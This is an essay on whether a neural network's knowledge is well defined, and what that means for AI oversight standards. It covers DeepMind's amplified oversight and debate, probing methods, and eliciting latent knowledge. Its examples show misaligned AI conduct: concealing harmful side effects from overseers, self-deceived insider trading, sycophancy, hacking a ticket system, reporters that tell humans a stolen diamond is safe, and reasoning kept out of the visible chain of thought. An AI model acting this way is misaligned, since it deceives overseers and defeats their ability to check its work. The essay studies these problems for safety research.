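# Whether "what the model knows" is well defined for neural networks

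## The oversight standard and the knowledge it refers to

Whether a neural network knows anything definite is a question in both AI safety and the philosophy of mind. People who work with AI models often say that a model knows French, or knows that the code it has just written contains a bug, and it usually doesn't matter how literally they mean it. The question became practical when researchers planned ways to check the work of systems more capable than the people checking it. Some of these plans use as their standard an ideal overseer who knows whatever the AI knows. If "whatever the AI knows" doesn't refer to anything definite, the standard is also undefined, and nobody can say how far a real overseer falls short of it.

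Most of the discussion concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Such a model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterward, from one conversation to the next. Given a piece of text, the model uses the weights to compute another set of numbers, the activations, which are specific to that text and which it uses to choose what to write next. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, including its instructions, any attached documents and the conversation so far. A fact can affect an output because training left some trace of it in the weights or because it appears in the context, and in both cases it does so through the activations.

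Researchers commonly look for such facts in two ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model has just read is in French. Or they can read the model's chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and takes it back in as input.

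A model's chain of thought is not always an accurate list of its reasons, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) points out. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that the unfaithful cases tend to be easy tasks, where the model could have reached its answer without writing anything down. On hard tasks it needs the written steps, so they must contain relevant information. This argument holds only while models do their hard thinking in text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that in September 2026 safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in text.

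### The parity standard

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks), gives an explicit version of the ideal. It starts from a principle it calls informed oversight, which goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The paper uses "misalignment" to mean that an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. According to the paper, misalignment would be ruled out if we "know everything that the AI “knew” when producing its output" (the quotation marks around "knew" are in the original) and "always correctly endorse those outputs".

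The reasoning is that a misaligned output comes from something inside the system that its designers would reject, so overseers who could see everything inside and never misjudged it would reject every such output. Suppose the system proposes a plan with harmful side effects and the overseer asks what they are. The system either describes them honestly or decides to hide them. Shah and colleagues say a decision to hide them would appear in the system's cognition, where a fully informed overseer would find it.

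"Always" covers many outputs, including responses to inputs that nobody has thought of yet. Shah and colleagues therefore aim only for informed oversight "on a single input-output pair", meaning one request and the system's response to it. They call research with this narrower aim amplified oversight. Its goal is human feedback on the pair that is as good as it would be if the person giving it "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

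We can call this the parity standard, since it puts the overseer on a par with the AI. Shah and colleagues leave the other inputs to separate work on robust training, which looks for situations where a model would go wrong, and on monitoring after release.

The parity standard replaces always endorsing correctly with unlimited reflection, and knowing everything the system knows with understanding the reasons for its outputs. Shah and colleagues argue that someone who knew everything the system knows would understand why it produced its outputs. But an overseer can understand the reasons without knowing everything. A model that drafts a lease also contains information about Portuguese verbs, which the overseer doesn't need in order to understand every reason behind the lease. So the parity standard depends on less of the system's information than informed oversight does. However, it requires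 deciding which information counts as a reason for a particular output, and that may be no better defined than everything the system knows.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's short summary of the plan, illustrates the need for such a standard with Move 37. The Go program AlphaGo played this move although it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Even expert players didn't realise how good it was, though presumably they would have if they had understood AlphaGo's reasons.

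To get at the reasons, Shah and colleagues favour debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. They imagine a model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but a second AI could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could judge quickly. They hope that a debater that gives an answer other than the best it knows will lose to an opponent that can expose it.

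In experiments on debate, researchers often create a definite knowledge gap by letting the debaters read a passage while the judge sees only short verified quotes from it. The rest of the passage is then what the AI knows and the judge doesn't. Shah and colleagues count this as an advantage of the design because it gives "a clear operationalization of intrinsic reasons" behind the AI's behaviour. They grant that a future gap between people and AI will probably include much else, such as reasoning ability and persuasiveness. They also report that in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate without hidden information did not do significantly better than asking the weaker judge model directly. Outside the laboratory there is no hidden passage, so "what the AI knows" needs another definition.

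The plan is still current. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar called the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overall vision. They said that most of its amplified oversight effort was going into debate experiments, which had not yet been published.

### What counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues stipulate what it means for an AI system to "know" that it is causing harm. Their "expansive notion of knowledge" covers the AI system and its training process together. An output is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training.

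A factor can count as an intrinsic reason even if the system can't state it. For example, if researchers could train a probe to predict the factor from a language model's activations, the factor counts, and the model "knows" about it in this sense.

Extrinsic reasons, by contrast, lie in the outside world. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a joke about death. The joke would normally be funny, but here it is harmful because the user is at a funeral, which nobody has told the AI.

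The notion covers heuristics the system learned in training, which Shah and colleagues compare to a person's unconscious biases. One of their examples is sycophancy. In an earlier study, a model that commented on arguments agreed with the user's stated view of them 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest two possible intrinsic reasons for this. Human raters may have given better marks during training to answers that matched their own opinions. Part of the model may infer what the user feels about the argument and bias the evaluation to match. These examples illustrate their two categories of intrinsic reason, incorrect inputs to training and flawed cognition, which they say "may not be clearly separable".

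Their stock-trading example stretches the word further. Training rewards an AI for making money and penalises it when it is caught trading on inside information. This may produce a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent part. In ordinary English this trader does not know that it did anything wrong, but under the expansive notion the harm still counts as knowing harm.

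The stipulation has a sensible motive. Shah and colleagues want to catch every harm that comes from something wrong with the system itself, which surely includes harm from a system that has learned to deceive itself. But the stipulation conflates a factor's influence on the system with the system's knowledge that harm will follow, and these usually occur separately. A loan-scoring model may mark down applicants from a minority group without containing any information that this is unfair, and so without knowing of the harm in any ordinary sense.

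Including the training process raises a further difficulty. Shah and colleagues hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input, because misalignment is a property of the model and not of its surroundings. But a rater's bad habit two years ago is a fact about history, and examining the model won't reveal it unless it left a trace that somebody could recover from the network. How much effort may go into recovering it, and whose, depends on what "in principle" means.

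### Misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues also use knowledge to separate two of their four areas of AI risk, misalignment and mistakes. A case is misalignment if the system knew that its output would lead to harm the developer didn't intend, and a mistake if it didn't know. They again explain "know" in terms of intrinsic reasons. For example, an AI that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. So does an AI that designs a compound on request without knowing that the compound has destructive properties. Informed oversight would not have helped with the compound, because an overseer who knew everything the AI knew still wouldn't have known of the danger.

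For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, monitoring, and security measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider. For mistakes, they mainly propose making the system more capable, with ordinary safety engineering for the rest: keeping it out of extreme-stakes settings, checking its actions before they take effect, and releasing it in stages. They judge severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely and leave mistakes out of the paper's scope. Reclassifying a case from misalignment to mistake therefore takes it from the plan's main focus to outside its scope.

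A case can move from mistake to misalignment rather easily. One of the paper's examples of a mistake is the AI system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and advised people to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. If researchers built a better probe and found that it could pick out sarcasm from that system's activations, sarcasm would be a factor that the system could in principle predict. The case would then arguably be misalignment by the paper's own test, even though the system and its advice had not changed.

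Dragan and colleagues avoid the word in their summary and define misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. Their example is an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. This definition may be closer to what most people mean by misalignment, but it is not obviously better defined, since someone still has to determine what goal a network has.

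### A supply contract with one bad clause

An invented case will help compare the possible meanings of "knows". A small firm that makes hospital beds asks a language model to draft a contract with its steel tubing supplier. The draft is 120 pages long. On page 31, a renewal clause extends the contract for another five years unless the firm gives notice by 1 September. On page 88, a schedule lets the supplier announce its prices for the next term on 1 October. The firm must therefore decide whether to renew before it learns what it will pay.

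Taken alone, the renewal clause looks ordinary. The model's chain of thought at that point contains only the words "standard renewal clause". Nobody told the model to favour the supplier, but its training text included many supply contracts that suppliers' lawyers had written, in which such clauses are common. The firm's lawyer reads the draft, notices nothing and approves it. Did the model know that the clause would harm its client?

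This case differs from the joke at the funeral because the model wrote both dates itself and wasn't missing any outside fact. If a probe could read "bad for the buyer" from the activations at page 31, Shah and colleagues would count that as an intrinsic reason. They could also count the habit the model picked up from suppliers' lawyers, even if the activations represented no harm. The firm would probably care whether the model had the information and drafted the clause anyway or copied a bad pattern.

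An overseer who met the parity standard would catch the clause in both cases. They would understand that the wording came from suppliers' contracts and, with unlimited reflection, would eventually connect the two dates, whether or not the model had. Real overseers have limited time and depend on an AI debater to point to pages 31 and 88, which it can do only if it has connected the dates itself. Oversight therefore depends more on what the AI knows when the overseer has less time to reflect.

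### Three complaints

People who say nobody can tell what a model knows may be making any of three objections, and each affects the parity standard differently.

The mildest complaint is that there is a fact about whether the model knew the clause was harmful, but the overseers lack the means to find it. Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem. Some reasons may be hard to put into words because they rest on statistical patterns in a large body of data or on concepts with no short description in natural language. They want oversight to take account of such reasons anyway. If this complaint is right, the standard makes sense but is hard to meet, which is a reason to do more research.

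Another complaint is that what a model knows is definite only relative to some further choice. Whether a shop is nearby depends on whether you are walking or driving, and the question has an answer once you say which. What a model knows might similarly depend on the context it is working in, on who is reading its activations and with what tools, or on why someone is asking. The bed maker's model might count as knowing about the clause relative to a powerful probe but not a weak one. If this complaint is right, the parity standard is incomplete. Its users can complete it by stating their choice, but they must then justify it, and two laboratories that choose differently will hold their models to different standards under the same name.

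The most serious objection is that there is no fact about what the model knows. Shakespeare never settled how many hairs Hamlet had, so scholarship can't discover the number. If knowledge in neural networks is like that, then even after everyone has agreed on the context, the reader and the purpose, nothing makes it true or false that the model knew about the clause. The question is then indeterminate rather than unknown, since a determinate question has one correct answer whether or not anyone can find it. Two overseers could each claim to know everything the AI knew and disagree about the clause without either being wrong.

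The complaints differ in what an investigator could find out if she had the weights, every activation, the complete training data and unlimited time. If the knowledge is merely hidden, she can find it. If it is relative, she needs a more exact question before she can answer. If there is no fact about what the model knows, she can't answer even if she can describe everything that happened in the network.

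In practice the complaints are easy to mix up. Shah and colleagues discuss methods that search a network for its knowledge without any labelled examples of truth, and note that these aren't guaranteed to find the right thing. Such a method may find what the model itself knows, or what a simulated character knows, such as a supplier's lawyer whose style the model has adopted. This could mean that the model has knowledge of its own and the method can't distinguish it from the character's. It could mean that we must first specify whose knowledge we are looking for. Or the model may have no knowledge of its own apart from that of the characters it simulates. A better search method would solve only the first of these problems.

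## Knowledge as information that can be extracted from the network

The broadest answer to the question about the supply contract is that a network knows any fact that someone can extract from its internal state. Shah and colleagues come close to this answer when they count "all information contained in the system" as part of what it knows. Researchers can use probes to test whether a fact can be extracted.

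### What a probe finds

Suppose we want to find out whether the bed maker's model knew about the trap in its contract. We first have to define the fact, X, precisely enough to label examples. Let X be that the deadline for giving notice falls before the supplier announces its next prices, since "bad for the buyer" would be too vague. We then collect perhaps 10,000 contracts, half of them with this defect, and a lawyer marks which ones have it. We run the network on each contract and record its activations at a fixed point, such as at the last word of the pricing schedule and halfway through the network's layers (the successive stages of its computation). For each contract, we now have a list of several thousand numbers and a yes-or-no label.

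Next we train a classifier on 8,000 of these lists. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. We then test the probe on the 2,000 contracts we held back. Guessing would get about half of them right. If the probe gets 95% right, the activations carry information about X, because they were its only input.

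That result, though clear, may not show what the network worked out. Suppose one activation rises with the date of the notice deadline and another with the date of the price announcement. A linear probe can subtract one from the other, and the sign of the difference is X. The probe would score close to 100% even if the network had never compared the two dates. A low score wouldn't show that the network hadn't compared them, because a larger probe might have done better.

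So the result depends on how much computation we let the probe do. A definition of knowledge that didn't mention probes would be convenient.

### What the internal state rules out

Computer science has had one for decades. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set it out in their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), mainly for groups of computers that exchange messages and can't see each other's memory. We start by listing every situation that could arise. A machine knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every situation in which the machine would be in the same internal state as it is now. In symbols, for an actual situation s:

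The machine knows P in s if and only if P is true in every possible situation s′ with state(s′) = state(s).

Suppose a smoke alarm has two internal states, ringing and quiet, and only three situations are possible: a fire with the alarm ringing, burnt toast with the alarm ringing, and clean air with the alarm quiet. When the alarm rings, it "knows" that there is smoke, because there is smoke in both situations where it rings. It doesn't know that there is a fire, because the smoke might come from burnt toast. The designer ascribes this knowledge from outside and doesn't have to assume that the alarm thinks.

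Once we fix the possible situations and the internal states, the definition gives a definite answer, because each proposition is either true in all the matching situations or false in at least one. But the answer depends on which situations we count as possible. In a building without a kitchen, we might exclude the situations in which toast sets off the alarm, and then the same alarm in the same state knows that there is a fire.

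The machine therefore also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If P is true in all the matching situations, and Q follows from P, then Q is true in all of them too. Mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so the smoke alarm knows all of them, including those nobody has proved. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Fagin et al. treat it as a problem when describing agents with limited computing power. They also discuss a narrower notion called algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows only what its own algorithm can work out.

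When applied to a language model, the definition seems to count both too much and too little as knowledge. The model counts as knowing every theorem of arithmetic, but not as knowing that its client makes hospital beds, because someone who doesn't make them could have typed the same words and put the network in exactly the same state. We can exclude dishonest clients from the possible situations, or replace certainty with probability, as information theory does, but the model would still count as knowing every theorem.

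### What an unlimited reader could work out

In Claude Shannon's information theory, mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It obeys the data processing inequality, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. In other words, computing something from the data X can't add information about Y.

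A network computes its activations from its input and weights, so the activations hold no more information about the world than the input and weights already did. We could store the weights on one disk and the contract on another, never run the network, and lose no information by Shannon's measure. If knowledge is information in this sense, the model knew about the trap before anyone ran the network.

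This creates a problem for oversight. By the same measure, an overseer who holds the weights and the full input has all the information that the AI has, so sending her the files would be enough to achieve parity. The lawyer who missed the trap would also count as knowing about it, since both dates were in the draft on her desk. If we instead measure the AI by what an unlimited reader could extract and the lawyer by what she understands, no human will ever meet the standard.

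Factoring illustrates the problem. Suppose a network stores the number 3599, which is 60² − 1, or (60 − 1) × (60 + 1) = 59 × 61. Both factors are prime, and anyone who has the number can work them out in a minute, so it is only a slight stretch to say that the network has the factors. Now suppose it stores the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. The product still determines both primes, so a reader with unlimited computing power could extract them, and under the possible-situations definition the network knows them.

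Examples of products that nobody can factor go out of date. The usual ones are the RSA challenge numbers, published to test RSA encryption. In September 2026, Weis published the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number in *RSA-896* (2026), having found them with Anthropic's Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. According to the online tracker *Is RSA broken?*, the smallest challenge still open as of 1 December was RSA-280, a 928-bit number, and factoring the 2048-bit number, RSA-2048, would take an estimated 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 by the same method.

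A network that stored RSA-896 all through that September didn't change when Weis factored the number on the 19th, but what other people could get out of it did. What people can extract is still changing. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, while 2048-bit keys remained secure. There were also rumours that month of a fast general method for factoring at OpenAI or Anthropic, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explained that the result Anthropic was about to publish was a quantum algorithm for a different family of problems, and that he couldn't trace the other code-breaking rumours to their origin.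 If someone did find a fast general method for factoring, many networks would, on the present definition, immediately gain a great deal of knowledge without changing.

The obvious repair is to stop assuming an unlimited reader. Researchers in three fields have proposed ways to do so.

### Control tasks

The first repair comes from linguistics. Researchers had been training probes to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on from a language model's activations, and treating high scores as evidence that the model had learned grammar. But a probe can score well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag that it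 keeps wherever it appears. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does nearly as well on the control task is good at memorising, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their skill. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks used as probes, with similar accuracy on the real task.

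Researchers still use this method, and they now design the control around the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a model's internal state from some point in its chain of thought into another run would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

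Control tasks have had critics from early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task doesn't look much like language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to get tags out of the model, and this method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traced the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that a model's representations can't contain information about random labels. I think it is reasonable to doubt this assumption, because activations that identify a word also determine whatever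 tag we have assigned to it.

Even a probe that passes a control task may do the important step itself, as the probe that subtracts one date from the other does. If we gave each pair of dates a random label, a linear probe would do badly on this control task, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property. But here the activations encode the two dates, and the probe compares them. Control tasks detect probes that memorise labels, so they would not detect that this probe does the subtraction.

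### Usable information

Xu and colleagues put the reader into the definition of information itself. They begin with a class V of readers, meaning all the prediction rules that someone with given resources could use. Each reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and pays a penalty of −log₂ p when it gave the true answer probability p. Write H_V(X | A) for the lowest average penalty that any reader in V can achieve on X when it sees the activations A, and H_V(X) for the lowest it can achieve without them. The usable information is the difference:

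I_V(A → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | A)

If half of our contracts have the defect, a reader without the activations can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, which is a loss of 1 bit per contract. If the best reader in V can use the activations to give the right answer a probability of 90% every time, its loss is about 0.15 bits per contract. The activations then hold about 0.85 bits of usable information about the defect for that class of readers.

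The usable information in the same activations may differ with the class of readers, V. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and X is true when their signs differ. A linear probe can't extract any information about X from them, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A reader that can multiply the two numbers gets the full 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a representation with a highly nonlinear encoding can contain much information but little that is usable. When V contains every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon information.

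This removes the oddity about the network that nobody switched on. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted text hold equal Shannon information, but someone who can only read ordinary language gets almost nothing from the first and a lot from the second. Decryption increases the usable information, and a network's layers can do the same for a contract. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing only makes existing information easier to use and creates no new information, so this isn't really a violation.

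These are averages over many contracts, whereas the parity standard concerns one request and one response. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes both the average and a version for single cases. If the activations raise a reader's probability for the true answer from 50% to 90%, they supply 0.85 bits. If they lower it from 50% to 20%, they supply −1.3 bits, and the reader would have done better to ignore them.

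### Extractors in cryptography

Cryptographers needed to define knowledge because a machine may have to prove that it knows a secret key without revealing the key, and they had to specify what makes such a proof sound. Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave what became a standard definition in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992). It requires an extractor, a single program that can recover the secret from any machine that convinces the verifier often enough. The extractor may run the machine repeatedly and restart it from an earlier point with a different question. The extractor's expected running time must be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, divided by p − κ, where p is the machine's chance of convincing the verifier and κ is the chance the definition allows for convincing the verifier without knowing the secret.

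A simplified version of a protocol by Claus Schnorr shows how extraction works. The machine has a secret number s. It picks a random number r and commits to it, the verifier sends a question c, and the machine answers with r + c × s. One answer doesn't give away s, because r is unknown. But the extractor can restart the machine just after it has committed to r. Asked with c = 2 the machine answers 18, and asked with c = 5 it answers 39. The difference, 21, is three times the secret, so s is 7. (The real protocol uses arithmetic in which this can't be done from the public values alone.)

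Overseers who hold a network's weights can restart it in the same way. Bellare and Goldreich's definition also requires one extractor that works for every instance, so a program with a stored answer doesn't count. Without this requirement, a program that only prints the factors of one number would qualify. Such a program exists for any number, and anyone can write one for RSA-896 now that Weis has published its factors.

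However, the definition doesn't fully carry over to oversight. When a problem is easy, the extractor can solve it without consulting the machine, so every machine satisfies the definition. The definition also relies on our being able to recognise the secret when we see it, as we can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Overseers often have no such check for whether an output is harmful, which is why they want to know what the AI knows.

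### The reader that the parity standard needs

The question of what a network knows has a definite answer once we fix the class of readers, the cases to test, and the score that counts as success. This supports the complaint that knowledge is relative to a further choice, but counts against the complaint that there is no fact of the matter. The parity standard then depends on the class of readers, which Shah and colleagues don't specify when they define intrinsic reasons. Their probe test sets no limit on the size of the probe, or on the data and computing we may use for it.

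Their own examples require some limit on how much the reader can calculate. In one, a system designs a compound with unexpected destructive properties, which is supposed to count as a mistake. But the system had the compound's structure, and a capable model's weights contain a good deal of physics and chemistry. A reader without such a limit might well calculate from these what the compound would do. The danger would then be information contained in the system, and the case would count as misalignment instead.

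Shah and colleagues refer to what the system could predict "in principle", which may suggest that the system itself should be the one extracting the information. But this doesn't specify how much computation it can use. A model that answers at once may fail to factor a number that it could factor by writing out the steps, and Claude helped to factor RSA-896 with ten days and enough graphics processors.

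If the limit on extraction methods is so low that overseers can use only linear probes, a model could hold damaging information in a form that those probes can't read, and by that standard it wouldn't know the information. A high limit would count the model as knowing conclusions that nobody, including the model, has drawn.

A reasonable limit on the computation used to extract a fact is about the amount the network used to produce its output. If extraction takes far more than that, the network can't have worked the fact out and acted on it. Training might have worked it out earlier and stored the result, but the network would still need a way to retrieve it with little computation, and a reader could use the same method. The limit has to apply to running the reader, since finding a good one may take much more computation. It rules out the factors of RSA-2048, unless training somehow supplied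 them, but allows the trap in the supply contract, because comparing two dates takes very little computation, whether or not the network ever used the comparison.

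## Knowledge as information the network uses for its task

A network can hold a fact in an easily readable form and still not use it. If the order of the two dates in the supply contract made no difference to anything the model wrote, many people would say that the model didn't know about the trap, however well a probe could detect it. Paul Christiano has suggested a narrower definition of knowledge that is consistent with this view. He needed it for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about things its overseers can't observe.

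### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

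Some of the best-rated actions may keep the diamond safe. Others may swap it for a convincing fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video will look just as good. But the predictor could hardly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft unless it had somehow accounted for the fake or the picture. In this sense it seems to know that something is wrong, and the owner would like to ask it about that.

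Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter has to learn from examples with correct answers, which people can supply only for scenes simple enough to follow. They hope that a reporter trained on easy scenes will also answer honestly about hard ones.

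Two very different reporters would do equally well on the easy scenes. The direct translator finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe. People are right about the easy scenes, so both reporters give the same answers there and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ only when the AI finds a trick that people can't see through, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there. If people make mistakes labeling the training scenes, the simulator has the lower loss because it repeats their mistakes.

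Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator and found that none works in the worst case. One was to penalise complicated reporters. The translator might be simpler because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to ours, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could favour the simulator if the predictor is large enough.

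### Behaving differently because of a fact

This assumes the predictor knows about the theft. In an online discussion of the report, Christiano said he would describe a model as knowing the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. The SmartVault predictor meets this condition. It forecasts an empty pedestal if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera alone, but a diamond on the pedestal if the thief also puts up a picture. Distinguishing these cases makes its forecasts more accurate.

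The definition doesn't require self-knowledge. A model's behaviour could depend on X even though nothing in the model represents that dependence. The model would then know X but might be unable to report that it was using X.

To apply the definition to the supply contract, suppose we change the deadline for giving notice on page 31 from 1 September to 1 December and let the model write the rest again. If page 88 still has the supplier announcing its prices on 1 October, the model probably wasn't tracking the order of the two dates. If the announcement moves to 1 January, the draft depends on the deadline. Training could well have produced this dependence. If suppliers' contracts usually put the price announcement after the deadline, a model that keeps to this order will predict their text better, which lowers its loss.

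That would show that the model used the order of the dates, but not that it knew the order was bad for its client. To test whether it knew this, we would have to change the harm without changing the dates, for instance by adding a clause on page 40 that lets the buyer cancel after seeing the new prices. If page 88 came out the same either way, the harm made no difference there, and we would have no evidence that the model knew about it in Christiano's sense.

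The words "in order to get a lower loss" must refer to why training left the model with this dependence, because a finished model usually has no loss to reduce. Suppose the bed maker's model writes shorter warranties for clients with foreign addresses because of an accident of training that never improved its predictions. It responds to the address, but not in order to get a lower loss, so this response doesn't count as using knowledge, although an overseer would still want to know about it.

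In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues list several signs that a model knows its answer to a question is wrong. The question should be about something definite in the world, and the right answer should differ greatly from the model's. That thing should have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model should understand how people talk about it. It should also matter to the model's loss. Some feature of the model's computation should track it reliably and lower the loss by doing so. On the input at hand, the model's output should score much better in the real world than it would in a world where the wrong answer was right.

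They don't offer the list as a definition. They say a model could know something without showing all of these signs, and they allow that a model might show them all and still not really know it.

### If 113327 had been composite

The last sign on the list compares the real world with one in which the facts are different. Christiano used the same kind of comparison in an earlier essay, *Towards formalizing universality*. In his example, a program takes in the number 113327 and outputs 1. We observe that it would have output 0 if 113327 had not been prime, and we conclude that the program "knows" that 113327 is prime.

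This seems right for a program that tries to divide the number by each of the 67 primes up to 331, which is enough to establish that it is prime. But 113327 couldn't have been composite. We can describe a world in which the thief stayed at home and work out what the camera would have shown. To describe a world in which 113327 is composite, we would have to give it a factor, perhaps 7. But 7 × 16189 is 113323, so we would have to suppose that multiplication works differently. The program also relies on multiplication, and the supposition doesn't determine what the program would then do. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a logical counterfactual. Christiano wrote that his test involves them and that he wasn't clear whether it could be made precise.

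One way to make precise what it means for a program to know that 113327 is prime is to run it on composite numbers, such as 113323, and see whether it outputs 0. The answer then depends on which composites we try. A program that looks only at the last digit, and outputs 0 if the number is even or ends in 5, gives 0 for about two-thirds of the composite numbers near 113327. Christiano suggests that a program knows a number is "probably prime" if it probably would have output 0 for a composite, so this program might qualify. But if we try only composites that end in 7, it outputs 1 every time and seems to know nothing about primes.

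A better program can have the same problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the Fermat primality test. To test a number n, we pick a random smaller number a, raise it to the power n, and divide the result by n. The number passes if the remainder is a. For example, if a is 2, then 7 passes because dividing 2⁷ = 128 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, while 9 fails because dividing 2⁹ = 512 by 9 leaves a remainder of 8.

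Every prime passes the Fermat test, and most composites fail for most choices of a. But a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A program that ran the test many times on 113327 would almost certainly have output 0 if given an ordinary composite instead, but would have output 1 if given a Carmichael number. ARC uses the test as an analogy for being unable to recognise tampering with a sensor. A number can pass because it is prime or for some other reason, just as a camera can show a diamond because one is there or because someone has faked the picture.

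We must also decide whether the program itself may change when we imagine different facts. Suppose a program looks up 113327 in a stored list of primes. If we hold the list fixed, the program would output 1 even if 113327 were composite. If we let the list change and assume its maker checked each number, 113327 wouldn't be on it if it were composite. Similarly, a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". If the capital were Sydney but the model's weights were the same, it would still write "Canberra". By that test, the model doesn't know any of the general facts stored in its weights. We can say it knows them only if we assume that its training text would have changed with the facts.

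These difficulties also arise outside number theory. Given a piece of code and an exact specification of what it should do, whether the code has a bug is a mathematical fact. So when we say that a model knew its code had a bug, and mean that it would have written something else if the code had been correct, we need to say which correct code we are comparing it with. The question then has an answer, but a different comparison could give a different one. This supports the complaint that what a model knows is relative to a further choice.

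### Whether clear cases are enough

Christiano admits that his definition isn't well defined. He has called this the main way in which ELK is not well defined, and said that he would love to fix it. He thinks researchers can manage without a fix for now by concentrating on failures in which the model obviously knows the right answer. In his view, complicated border cases will matter only once some method works in all the obvious ones, and he suspects that the progress needed to get there will resolve most of the ambiguity. He also remarked that arguments that ELK is impossible very often involve murky cases in which it isn't clear that the model knows.

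This is a good reply to anyone who wants to stop the research until the definition is finished. If the predictor has clearly predicted that the diamond will be stolen and the reporter says it is safe, the reporter has failed under any sensible definition. The remark about impossibility arguments is also fair. If it is unclear whether a model knows something, its failure to report it doesn't show that knowledge can't be elicited.

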